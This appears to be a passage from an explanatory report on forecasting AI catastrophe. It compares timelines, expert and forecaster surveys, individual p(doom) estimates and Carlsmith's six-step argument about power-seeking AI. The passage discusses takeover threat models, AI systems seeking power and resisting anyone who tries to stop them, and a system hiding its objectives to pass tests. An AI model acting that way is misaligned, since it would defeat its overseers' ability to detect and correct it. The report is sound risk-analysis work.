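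AI's time horizons are also shorter in ordinary work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If both kinds of horizon doubled every four months, a 33-fold gap would put real work about 20 months behind the benchmarks. Naam found that the gap was growing, so the delay could be longer.

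Even if Anthropic's research is going twice as fast, a superhuman AI researcher might not lead quickly to AI that surpasses experts at everything else. Tadepalli notes that people who expect slow progress often think AI's progress in other fields will be limited by how fast companies can collect data from them, and METR's evidence is only about AI research. This objection weakens the forecast for top-expert-dominating AI more than the forecast for the superhuman AI researcher.

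### From the milestone to losing control

The arrival of a superhuman AI researcher would not in itself mean that humans had lost control. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of this milestone arriving in 2027 at a little below 50%. He thought it unlikely, though realistic, that humanity would pass the point of no return that year. Forecasters have much less evidence for estimating what follows the milestone than for estimating when it will arrive.

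A detailed story can describe one possible sequence of events, but it doesn't establish how likely that sequence is. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AI systems would have the goals they have in the AI 2027 story, but he and his co-authors had to choose something specific.

Another approach is to start from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in a set of similar past cases, called a reference class. The best forecasters typically start there and then adjust for what is different about the new case. The researcher Zach Freitas-Groff tried this for superhuman AI in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, using six kinds of reference class. One was the arrival of a much more intelligent species, as when humans reached new continents and many large animals died out. The weighted average chance of extinction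 in this class was about 7%. Another was known threats to humanity, such as asteroids, supernovas and biological weapons, where the average was about 0.005%. Choosing between these two classes therefore changes the estimate more than a thousandfold.

Past inventions that seemed threatening form another class. None of them has caused human extinction, but that does not show the chance is zero. Freitas-Groff started from a standard statistical assumption, a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, under which the estimated chance for the next invention after n harmless ones is

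0.5 / (n + 1).

The estimate is 4.5% if ten past inventions count as threatening, and 0.6% if 80 do. There is no objective way to count them, and with no extinctions in the record, the result depends heavily on the starting assumption.

Combining the classes in various ways, Freitas-Groff estimated the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. He also estimated that AI would end up controlling between 5% and 60% of humanity's current resources. He suggested that the risk of existential catastrophe, including permanent disempowerment, should fall between the two ranges. That is hard to interpret, because a share of resources is not a probability. AI could control 20% of the world's resources with no chance of a takeover, or there could be a 20% chance that it controls everything. Freitas-Groff called the exercise rough and meant it as a starting point. It suggests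 that the risk is not negligible, but a forecaster's final estimate would depend mostly on the adjustments made afterward.

### Alexander's gaps

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, divided up the time after the milestone in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a post on his blog. His milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gave a 25% chance of it arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then estimated how long after AGI several other things would happen:

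| Time from AGI until | 25% chance it is under | 50% chance it is under | 75% chance it is under |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | – |
| AI could produce a century of technological progress in a year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| Point of no return | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

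Alexander's point of no return concerns one threat, an AI system that wants to eliminate humanity. He thinks reaching it probably requires either widely used superhuman AI or a superintelligence, which might not need to be widely used. An AI system that was extremely good at persuasion could bring it about sooner. He described his numbers for the gap between advanced AI and this point as a "hand-wavey" combination of his other numbers.

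Adding Alexander's median date for AGI (2034) to his median gap between AGI and the point of no return (10 years) gives 2044. If earlier AGI always comes with a shorter gap, the chance of passing the point of no return by 2044 is exactly 50%. If the length of the gap is unrelated to the date of AGI, his figures imply a chance between 25% and 50%. The two are probably linked, because Alexander cites AI's ability to improve itself as a reason both for earlier AGI and for shorter gaps to greater capabilities. This link also makes very early dates more likely. The chance of passing the point of no return by 2030 is 25% with a perfect link and at most 19% without one.

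His median gap is far longer than the few months that Kokotajlo and colleagues allowed in AI 2027 between AI surpassing every human at AI research and the point of no return. The two gaps start at different points, but the contrast still shows that even people who worked on the same scenario agree little about the second stage.

Passing Alexander's point of no return is not necessarily a catastrophe, because the AI systems might not want to harm anyone. He gives a 20% chance that the first ones to pass it will want to eliminate humanity, given how much effort companies currently put into safety. If they don't eliminate humanity, he gives a 30% chance that they permanently limit its potential in some other way, including by serving a brutal regime. Together these give a 44% chance of catastrophe once AI passes that point (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3). Other people's estimates vary widely.

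### Putting the two stages together

In this invented example of the whole calculation, a forecaster wants the probability that people irreversibly lose control of AI by the end of 2035. She uses the superhuman AI researcher as her milestone. For simplicity, she assumes that if the milestone arrives after 2031, people will not lose control by the deadline.

| Milestone arrives | Chance of arrival | Chance of losing control by 2035, given that arrival | Contribution |
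|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| 2028–2031 | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Later or never | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| **Total** | 100% | – | **21%** |

Another forecaster agrees with her about how dangerous the milestone is but expects it later. He gives the three periods 20%, 40% and 40%. His total is 0.2 × 30% + 0.4 × 20%, or 14%.

Accepting her timeline would raise his estimate by 7 percentage points only if his conditional probabilities stayed the same, and they might not. His probability is higher for early arrival (30%) than for later arrival (20%) partly because early arrival leaves more years before the deadline in which something could go wrong, perhaps by several routes. But it also leaves less time before the milestone to work out how to control such systems, train people and pass laws. If he learns that AI is advancing faster than he thought, he may decide that he had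 assumed more preparation than anyone will manage.

Suppose he therefore raises his conditional figures from 30% and 20% to 40% and 25%. With the earlier timeline, his total becomes 0.5 × 40% + 0.3 × 25% = 27.5%, almost double the original 14%. Nearly half of the increase comes from having less time to prepare.

Alexander thinks the probability of doom is 20 percentage points lower with a really good safety team that has years to work than with a mediocre team in a hurry. If advanced AI arrives early, progress afterwards may also be faster. In 17% of the AI Futures Project's December 2025 simulations, research sped itself up at least as strongly as in the median case of the AI 2027 model. The share was 35% among simulations in which the coding milestone arrived in 2027.

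Kokotajlo wasn't sure this pattern would hold. He partly suspected the opposite, because companies will own far more chips if the milestone arrives later, and AI could use them to improve itself extremely quickly. People would then have more time to prepare for the milestone but less time to react once it arrived, and the conditional probability might not be any lower.

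## What dates and probabilities do experts and forecasters give?

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict the future, asked a panel of experts how likely AI is to kill more than a tenth of humanity. Their median answer was 5% by 2100. In February, a group of people who lead work on AI safety and other existential risks had given a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. These estimates come from different groups and cover different events, so it is hard to tell how much the groups disagree. Almost all published estimates are hard to compare for the same reason.

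### A panel of experts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has answered questions about AI in regular waves since June 2025. The first waves included more than 300 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy research. The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth wave, which included the risk questions. The main question was about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, or more than 800 million people at today's population. The experts answered for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

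If progress is slow, the median expert gave a 0.08% chance of such a catastrophe by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute summarises this as roughly a fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

The experts' overall figures, without assuming either world, were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. These show roughly how much weight they gave to rapid progress. If the slow and rapid worlds were the only possibilities and the chance of the rapid one were w, the figure for 2050 would be

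(1 − w) × 1% + w × 5% = 2%,

which gives w = 25%. The true calculation is messier, because progress could fall somewhere in between and the medians of separate questions need not fit together. Still, someone who is nearly sure that progress will be rapid should take 5% from this panel as its figure for 2050, and not 2%. The experts also answered before the Hugging Face intrusion in July and before the evidence from Anthropic that led Lifland and colleagues to shorten their timelines in November.

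The panel's figure excludes disempowerment without mass death, even if it were permanent, and a takeover that killed 5% of humanity. It would include AI systems crashing the world's power grids and 900 million people starving, even if the survivors switched the systems off and rebuilt. The figure is therefore neither a maximum nor a minimum for the chance of an irreversible catastrophe.

In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach the 10% threshold, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. Most of the panel expects smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, while the median superforecaster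 gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Both the experts and the superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035.

The experts also estimated the risk of an equally large catastrophe from any cause. With rapid progress, the median was 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for AI alone. The institute calculated AI's share of each expert's total, and the median share was about two-thirds with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Some experts thought AI was becoming so involved in everything that a disaster without it was hard to imagine, while others thought the other dangers were substantial.

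Results like these can be misreported, as happened with an earlier LEAP question. In its first report, in 2025, the institute gave experts' probability of rapid AI progress by 2030 as 23%. But it had asked them what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the closest match to reality. Readers objected that a scenario can be the closest match without coming true, and that an expected share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win the election. Similarly, an expert who expects 23% of colleagues to choose "rapid" may think it almost certain that "slow" will get more votes.

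The institute corrected the report, which now describes 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. Nobody gave 23% as the probability of that scenario, so it isn't the right weight for combining the later catastrophe figures, even though it is close to the 25% in the calculation above.

### The same question put to AI models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also began publishing forecasts by AI models, a project introduced in its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The project uses the median forecast from four of the most capable models, each from a different family. The first four were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Every week, each model searches the web and submits its probabilities with a short explanation, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook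 (AIRO)* (2026).

On 10 September, the models' median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 median is three times the experts' overall figure. Individual models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

The institute also asked how the forecasts would change if AI improved faster than expected over the next six months. Assuming progress at the 75th percentile of each model's own predictions, meaning faster than three-quarters of the predicted outcomes, raised its forecast for 2030 by a typical factor of 1.42. That would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. The increase is much smaller than the one between the panel's slow and rapid worlds, but a somewhat better benchmark score next March is also a much milder condition than AI that surpasses the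 best humans at everything by 2030.

The institute argues that these numbers should be taken seriously because one AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July. But a model that searches the web for forecasts of AI catastrophe is likely to find LEAP's, so the models are not an independent check on the experts.

### People who work on existential risk

The Summit on Existential Security is a small, invitation-only meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people put the probability at 70% or more, which helps explain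 why the mean is higher than the median.

The question does not mention AI. Most respondents presumably had AI in mind, but one wrote that extinction was fairly hard to bring about and that most of their probability came from indirect effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. Respondents also understood disempowerment differently. One put extinction below 10% and disempowerment much higher, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, after careful reflection, still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were gone.

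When asked about priorities, 43 of the same 59 people wanted more work on takeovers by people who use AI, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, the whole group wanted slightly less work on takeovers by AI systems with goals of their own. The question was about where extra effort should go, so the answers don't show which danger they think is bigger. But if some of them count a permanent dictatorship as human disempowerment, part of the 25% has nothing to do with AI systems escaping human control.

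The organisers also asked when there would be a 50% chance of AGI, which they defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The median answer was 2033. People with shorter timelines tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so in a simple linear model timelines account for about 6% of the variation in those estimates.

Timelines matter a lot in the two-stage calculation, but the link here is probably weak partly because the deadline is 2100. Moving AGI from 2036 to 2031 greatly changes the chance of a catastrophe by 2035 but hardly changes the chance that AGI arrives before 2100. With the later deadline, an earlier AGI date would affect the risk mainly by leaving less time to prepare. Half of the group also gave dates between 2031 and 2036, so timelines did not differ much.

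Critics objected strongly to the sample. One said the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of views, and guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. He also said some widely read memos for the meeting might have influenced the answers on priorities by arguing for more attention to takeovers by people. One of the organisers accepted that an event about existential risk selects for people who worry about it, but thought many respondents had probably filled in the survey before reading the memos. Another critic thought only a few attendees were leading thinkers, so averaging everyone's answers would obscure those few people's views.

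Selection also affects the timelines, because someone who thinks AGI is a century away is unlikely to make a career of preventing it from killing everyone. The survey is good evidence of what one influential community believes, but poor evidence of what AI experts in general believe.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In autumn 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Their answers predate today's leading AI systems, so they are best read as a baseline.

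The group asked about outcomes as bad as extinction in four ways and gave each respondent two of the questions. The median answer was 5% for three of the questions and 10% for the other, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The question with the 10% median asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI. Another question asked about the same outcome from AI advances of any kind. Its median should have been at least as high, because a catastrophe with one particular cause cannot be more likely than a catastrophe with any cause. Different people answered the two versions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but describing a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

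Wording affected the dates even more. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines would be able to fully automate every occupation by 2116. The two events are not identical, but 69 years is a very long gap between them. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one in the group's previous survey, conducted only a year before.

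Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a more basic criticism from Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He was one of roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited to take its survey, but he declined after reading the questions because he thought many were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. About 14% of those invited took part. If many others declined for the same reason, the respondents would be more worried than the field as a whole.

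AI Impacts replied to its critics that the finding holds across all four questions, so it does not depend on the wording of one. A fairly neutral question asked people to divide their probability between outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, and the median for extremely bad was still 5%. That is decent evidence that the framing did not produce the result. But we still don't know what the 86% who never answered would have said, or whether respondents thought hard about the number, since 5% is a natural answer for something that seems unlikely but hard to rule out.

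Sixty-eight per cent of the respondents thought that good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question about what worried them most about AI, without mentioning extinction, then sorted the answers by hand. Only 3% put existential risks first. In its own account, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team says the survey suggests they are not.

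That goes further than the evidence. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction might still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The open question measures what comes to mind first, while AI Impacts' questions measure what people say when asked about extinction, so both results could be accurate for the same population. The London team wrote that the answers were valuable for showing researchers' current concerns, not for predicting the future. The survey also took place in summer 2024, before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer (Tech Brew, 2025). At that time, 54% of the researchers thought AI had more benefits than risks, and 9% thought the opposite.

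In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. A preference about policy cannot be converted into a probability, so this result does not establish a reversal since 2024. Someone might want a slowdown because they find a 1% chance of extinction intolerable, or because they worry about jobs.

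The term "catastrophe" can also cover much smaller events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) describes a Delphi study of 272 experts, a method in which participants typically see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. The experts thought that if nobody acted to reduce the risks, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk were each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years. With practical precautions, the number fell to five. According to the University of Queensland (2026), a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A cyberattack costing more than $100 billion would therefore qualify, even though people could recover from it completely.

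Even for events of this size, experts seem to disagree. A chart of the Delphi results in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) puts the chance that dangerous AI capabilities alone cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5%. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance of their smaller event by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031 if it came at all. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031. LEAP's figure might be expected to be higher, because its threshold for deaths was 50 instead of a million and its financial threshold was the same. The Delphi experts assumed that nobody would take further precautions, which may explain the difference, or they may have been a more worried group.

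### What individuals said in 2026

People in the AI industry often call their personal estimate a "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom". Scribner points out that doom can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

Many of these estimates appeared in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected statements by nine researchers and executives, including Coxon. Hubinger gave his forecast of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade in reply to Coxon. In the same post, he wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called the pace of development terrifying but said he did not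 know what probability to give extinction.

Paul Christiano's statement that month was the closest to a forecast of irreversible loss of control. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and warned that most people could die. He gave no number, and "very near term" might mean one year or five. The warning is notable mainly because Christiano had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe.

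Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of human extinction at about 50%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), which quotes him from an interview, notes that he set no time horizon. It also cites a news report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. His overall estimate could be much lower if he thinks governments will probably act.

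Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction and called this "ridiculously high", The Jerusalem Post reported on 29 September in *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He gave no deadline in that statement, which comes from a collection of videos made by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, to let worried researchers speak directly to the public. Researchers who are not worried had little reason to take part or to reply to Coxon.

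Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave a figure for takeover instead of extinction. In a comment on the February survey, he put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. On what would follow, he mostly agreed with Ryan Greenblatt, who expects a takeover to kill about half of all living people on average and to end in extinction about 25% of the time. Together these imply

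P(takeover within ten years that leads to extinction) = 0.35 × 0.25 = 8.75%.

So although 35% sounds much more pessimistic than Hubinger's "more than 10%", the extinction probabilities they imply could be quite close. They do not match exactly, because Greenblatt counts extinctions up to 300 years after the takeover.

Estimates also change as other people repeat them. Scribner reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 10–25% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute cites him as giving a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Extinction is the narrowest and worst kind of catastrophic outcome, so a reader who saw only the second version would think Amodei far more worried about extinction than the first implies.

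At the low end, Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, has said that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", in a post that Scribner quotes. That is hard to interpret without knowing how likely he thinks nuclear war is. According to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026), a study in The Lancet warned that malicious use of AI could cause human extinction this century but called the likelihood low, which could mean 5% or 0.01%. Superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, an earlier forecasting contest, gave a median probability of 0.38% for extinction by AI by 2100.

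Lists of individual estimates probably make the field look more alarmed than it is, because people who find the risk negligible seldom give a number. Some of those who do give one have little confidence in it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, put the risk at 10–20% in August and told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess".

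### The main figures together

| Who | When | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow AI progress | May–June 2026 | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of humanity | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
| LEAP experts, rapid AI progress | May–June 2026 | Same | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 1% / 5% / 10% |
| LEAP experts, overall | May–June 2026 | Same | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.3% / 2% / 5% |
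| Four AI models | September 2026 | Almost the same (at least 10%) | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.47% / 6% / 12.3% |
| 59 leaders in existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% (median), 34% (mean) |
| 2,778 AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Extinction or a similarly bad outcome from AI | None in most versions | 5% or 10% (medians) |
| 272 experts (Delphi) | Published June 2026 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy | Five years | Over 10% for each of 18 risks, if nobody acts |
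| Hubinger | September 2026 | Extinction | About 2036 | Over 10% |
| Shlegeris | 2026 | AI takeover | About 2036 | About 35% |
| Nanda | September 2026 | Extinction | None | At least 10% |
| Irving | 2026 | Extinction | None | About 50% |
| Christiano | September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | "Very near term" | No number |

Some of the differences in the table could come entirely from definitions. The leaders' 25% and the LEAP experts' 5% have nearly the same deadline, but only the leaders counted disempowerment. If most of the leaders' 25% was for disempowerment without mass death, the two groups might roughly agree on the risk of mass death.

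Different definitions don't explain the gap between Hubinger and the panel. Extinction would also meet LEAP's definition, because it would kill far more than 10% of humanity. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for extinction by 2036 therefore implies at least as high a chance of LEAP's event by then. The panel gave no figure for 2036, but if its estimate of the risk rises evenly between 2030 and 2050, the risk by 2036 would be about 0.8% overall and about 2% with rapid progress. That would make Hubinger at least five times as pessimistic as the panel, even assuming rapid progress.

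None of these groups forecast a date for the catastrophe itself, but forecasts with several deadlines contain information about when it might happen. Subtracting each figure from the next, then dividing by the number of years between them, gives the average risk added per year, in percentage points:

| Forecast | Until the end of 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, overall | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
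| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Four AI models | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.13 |

The experts' estimates spread the overall risk quite evenly over the century. If progress is rapid, more of the risk comes before 2050, and in the AI models' forecasts the yearly risk is highest between 2031 and 2050. In all three rows, a catastrophe that happens by 2100 is about as likely to come before the 2050s as after them. These are rough calculations from medians, which may come from different people at each deadline. By comparison, Hubinger's forecast works out at more than 1 percentage point a year over the next decade, and Shlegeris's forecast for takeover works out at 3.5 points a year.

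Part of the disagreement between worried people and sceptics may therefore be about timing. After the Forecasting Research Institute brought the two sides together to discuss their differences, they remained roughly 20 percentage points apart on the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100. But they were closer on the probability that AI would cause a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction within the next thousand years, with a median of 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned group. That question covered milder outcomes as well as a longer period, so timing is not the only possible explanation.

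## How likely is catastrophe if every step in a chain must happen?

To show the beliefs behind an overall probability of catastrophe, a forecaster can list the steps a catastrophe would require, estimate the probability of each and multiply them. Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He put the chance that AI systems seeking power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later raised it to more than 10%. His critics argue that multiplying many steps tends to make the estimate too low.

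### Carlsmith's six steps

The report is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand reasonably well what they could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Power is useful for almost any objective, so he worries that an APS system with the wrong objectives would try to gain power and resist anyone who tried to stop it.

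| Step | Probability, if all earlier steps happen | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building ones that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some of the systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
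| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Because each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, the steps don't need to be independent. For any chain of events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B),

and the same pattern continues for longer chains. The 40% at step 5 is therefore much higher than Carlsmith's overall chance of disempowerment. It applies only to a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage and people have evidently failed to prevent it.

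Carlsmith doubted step 2 mainly because collections of specialised systems might do most of the work without any of them being an APS system. He found step 3 harder to judge. Training selects systems that behave well on some measure, and developers don't directly control or understand the objectives that result. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and Carlsmith expected testing to reveal many problems beforehand. A system could hide its objectives to pass the tests, though he thought this required a fairly specific set of incentives.

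Carlsmith argues for step 4 on the grounds that many companies and governments will have APS systems and some will be reckless, which puts pressure on the others to keep up. But smaller accidents should provide warnings, and everyone has strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. Step 5 is a big jump from step 4, since a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith said he hadn't thought very much about step 6. Readers who want the chance of permanent disempowerment, whether or not it counts as an existential catastrophe, can stop at step 5.

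Carlsmith did not claim much precision. The product was about 1% when he used low estimates for every step and about 40% when he used high ones, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He also considered the product a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, because some of them could skip a step. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. His estimate excluded catastrophes in which people use AI to take power.

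### The rise to more than 10%

Carlsmith announced his higher estimate in a note dated May 2022, without giving reasons or new figures for the steps. One possible reason appears in his replies to Nate Soares's comments on the report, where he wrote that he was thinking of revising step 5, because a world with a trillion dollars of AI damage might be more likely to end in full disempowerment than he had assumed. If he changed only that step, it would have to rise from 40% to about 78% to bring the product to 10%.

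Progress in AI since then is a reason to raise the probabilities of the first two steps. In their November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues forecast that, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027. If they are roughly right, 65% by 2070 is too low for step 1. Companies already compete to sell AI agents that plan and act on their own, so step 2 also looks much more likely than 80%. If Carlsmith's other figures stay the same, treating step 1 as certain raises his original product to 7.9%, and treating both steps as certain raises it to 9.9%. The other figures might change too, since he had expected people to have decades to work on step 3.

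### What the reviewers thought

Twelve people who reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy made their probabilities public. Their overall estimates for 2070 ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest estimate and Soares the highest. Reviewers also included Lifland, Kokotajlo and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI. A group of superforecasters answered the same questions separately, and the table gives their final medians from May 2023.

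| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

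The individual steps show much more clearly than the totals where people disagree. Aschenbrenner's total is a tenth of Carlsmith's, yet the two gave identical answers to steps 2, 3 and 4. Aschenbrenner expected APS systems later and thought people could correct misbehaving systems fairly easily unless AI improved extremely fast. He also thought any system they failed to correct would probably have only subtly wrong values.

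Thorstad was more confident than Carlsmith that APS systems will be feasible by 2070. Nearly all of the gap between their overall estimates comes from steps 3 and 5, because Thorstad wanted a stronger argument that AI systems would seek power at all and doubted that they could permanently disempower humanity.

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps and far more optimistic about the last three. Their 40% at step 6 is partly an ethical judgement about how bad a future run by AI systems would be, and forecasting skill may not help much with that judgement.

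Some overall estimates are higher than the steps imply. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% overall. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their overall figure. Multiplying medians from different people can distort the result, but some individuals' estimates had the same gap. One superforecaster's answers multiply to 0.4%, but that person's overall estimate was 15%. Most of the others gave an overall estimate close to the product of their answers, perhaps because they had calculated it that way. The exceptions may have been thinking of catastrophes that skip a step, or they may have been too cautious about the steps.

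### The multiple-stage fallacy

The multiple-stage fallacy is the mistake of underestimating an event's probability by splitting it into too many steps and estimating each one cautiously. The name comes from *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of whether Donald Trump would become the Republican candidate for president. Silver listed six things Trump had to do, gave each a probability of 50% and concluded that his chance was about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote his post, Trump had done four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would do the other two, but prediction markets gave 74%, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

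Yudkowsky described three mistakes that often occur together. People fail to update the later steps on the success of the earlier ones, they overlook other ways of reaching the outcome, and they avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%. The effect of that caution grows with the number of steps:

| Probability given to every step | Product of 3 steps | Product of 6 steps | Product of 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
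| 50% | 13% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 7% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 28% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 54% |

Splitting a step into smaller ones would not change a consistent forecaster's total. If she gives a step 80% and then splits it into two equally likely parts, she has to give each part about 89% to keep the same total. But 89% can feel overconfident, so a less consistent forecaster might give each part 80% and lower the total without having learned anything. Someone who wants a low total can keep adding steps to get one.

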